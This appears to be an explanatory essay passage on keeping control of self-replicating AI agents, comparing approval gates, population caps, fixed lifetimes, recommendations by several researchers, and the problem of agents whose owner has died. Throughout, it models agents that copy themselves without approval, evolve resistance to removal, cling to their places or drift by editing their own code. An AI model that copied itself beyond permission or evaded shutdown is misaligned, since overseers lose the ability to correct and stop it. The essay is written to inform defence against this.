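An operator can also control copying directly. *Robot Evolution* proposes this for physical robots, which would reproduce only in a central facility. The facility could count the robots, limit how many it made each day, test each one before release and stop reproduction altogether. The software equivalent would be a platform that starts a new agent only after a person approves it.

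Approving 1,000 copies a day separately, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours of review. If the copies are exact and belong to only five versions, a reviewer could approve the versions instead, in 50 minutes.

Approval favours whatever the reviewer approves of, including agents that only look useful. It also gives an advantage to any variant that can copy itself without permission. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release about their work, Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that enable escape from it. They compare this to antibiotic resistance and conclude that humans must have complete control over AI reproduction.

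Suppose one agent in 10,000 can copy itself without approval and doubles at every step. If all the others double too, the ability gives it no advantage. If approval limits the others' growth to 5% a step, agents that copy themselves without approval make up half the population after about 14 steps.

Incomplete control can still work, though. Strict approval keeps the number of copies small, so an agent with this ability is less likely to arise. And a lineage that doubles at every step still shrinks if people remove more than half of its members in each step. Fast removal can therefore contain a lineage, at least until it evolves resistance to removal as well.

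Müller and colleagues also see a trade-off between an agent's usefulness and how easily people can control it. Selecting AI systems for intelligence might help them escape, whereas breeding cows for more milk doesn't. In the breeder's equation, the trade-off would be a negative covariance between capability and controllability. Operators would then have to reward controllability separately to prevent its decline. Nobody seems to have measured that covariance in a population of agents.

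A cap on the number of agents per owner limits the size of a problem but doesn't favour useful agents. In the worker and copier example, copiers took over even though the operator held the population at 1,000. Copiers win if the fastest copier fills each free place, but an owner can select for workers by giving the place to the version with the best record of checked work. Caps also inconvenience large legitimate operators and require the platform that enforces them to identify every owner. They make existing places more valuable, which favours agents that hold on to theirs.

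A fixed lifetime reduces the advantage of surviving longer but increases the advantage of copying quickly. In the keeper and copier example, suppose that half of all new copies find a server and account. Without a limit, a keeper leaves an average of 2.5 established copies over its life, and a copier leaves 1.25. If the operator shuts every agent down after five steps, the keeper leaves 1.02 and the copier 1.15. With a limit of three steps, both leave fewer than one and their lineages die out. If the limit is too long to have this effect, the operator also needs to require approval for copies. Users with long jobs have to arrange a handover each time an agent reaches its limit.

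### What researchers recommend

Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about the danger, but they agree that people should keep control of copying. Much less is known about how well specific measures work.

| Source | Main recommendations | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Control replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection so that deception and loss of control bring no advantage | The accuracy market shows that a payment rule can improve one measured trait, but it did not test deception or control of copying |
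| Hendrycks | Better objectives, internal constraints and inspection, and institutions that restrain selfish agents | Mostly arguments and examples from people and animals |
| Qu and colleagues | Watch for unusual purchases of computing power, make fully automated participation more costly, and check for humans in sensitive settings | Phone and human checks hindered OpenLife's agents, though not in a controlled test |
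| Rana and Singh | Lineage records, revocable versions, shutdown tests, and no unsupervised deployment by agents | No data of their own |

Hendrycks expects each of his measures to have weaknesses, so he recommends combining them. He suggests giving an agent an objective that balances the values of many people, so that it doesn't pursue a single goal at the expense of everything else. He also suggests giving the agent something like a conscience, which could block its harmful plans, and having groups of AI systems act together against exploitative ones. But he warns that selection could favour agents that sincerely believe they are more benevolent than they are, and an honesty check would not expose them.

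Ordinary malware provides some indirect support for exact copying, since it has spread for decades with little sign of evolving useful abilities. The best evidence for measuring copying directly is Ofria's final remedy in Avida, but this evidence rests on one researcher's recollection. No published experiment appears to have compared these remedies in a population of self-replicating language-model agents.

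### Agents without an owner

Most of these remedies need someone to approve copies, check work or pay the rent. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting imagine what happens when an agent's owner dies, loses the keys or belongs to an organisation whose members have stopped taking part. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional Ethereum blockchain standard dated February 2035.

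The standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the agent keeps working while its ownership is settled, and the heir has a limited time to claim it. If no one does, verified people vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a commons that people govern together.

This would require a reliable way to confirm that the owner is dead and the heir is human. In Hu and Fangting's scenario, every improvement to these checks brings back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that the blockchain was supposed to replace. They also leave open what happens if an heir refuses the agent, and acknowledge that complying with the standard would be voluntary.

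Hu and Fangting expect an ownerless agent to drift towards whatever keeps its wallet funded. That need not be harmful. If customers check what they buy, r can remain above 1, and the agent's descendants may go on doing useful work. But nobody is left to shut them down if the same work harms someone who isn't a customer. A single agent can also drift without evolution, through model updates, new memories or edits to its own code.

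A simpler rule would stop every agent unless its owner renewed it, say, every 90 days. A dead owner's agent would then shut down within three months, without anyone having to prove the death. But an owner who spent that long in hospital could lose a working business. The rule would also do little if owners renewed their agents without checking what the agents did.

Qu and colleagues would attach legal duties to the agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize its money even if no owner came forward. They would also keep some liability for anyone who materially enabled the agent's deployment or benefited from it, especially if required safeguards were missing. A hosting company that earned money from an ownerless agent would then have a reason to find out who was responsible for it.
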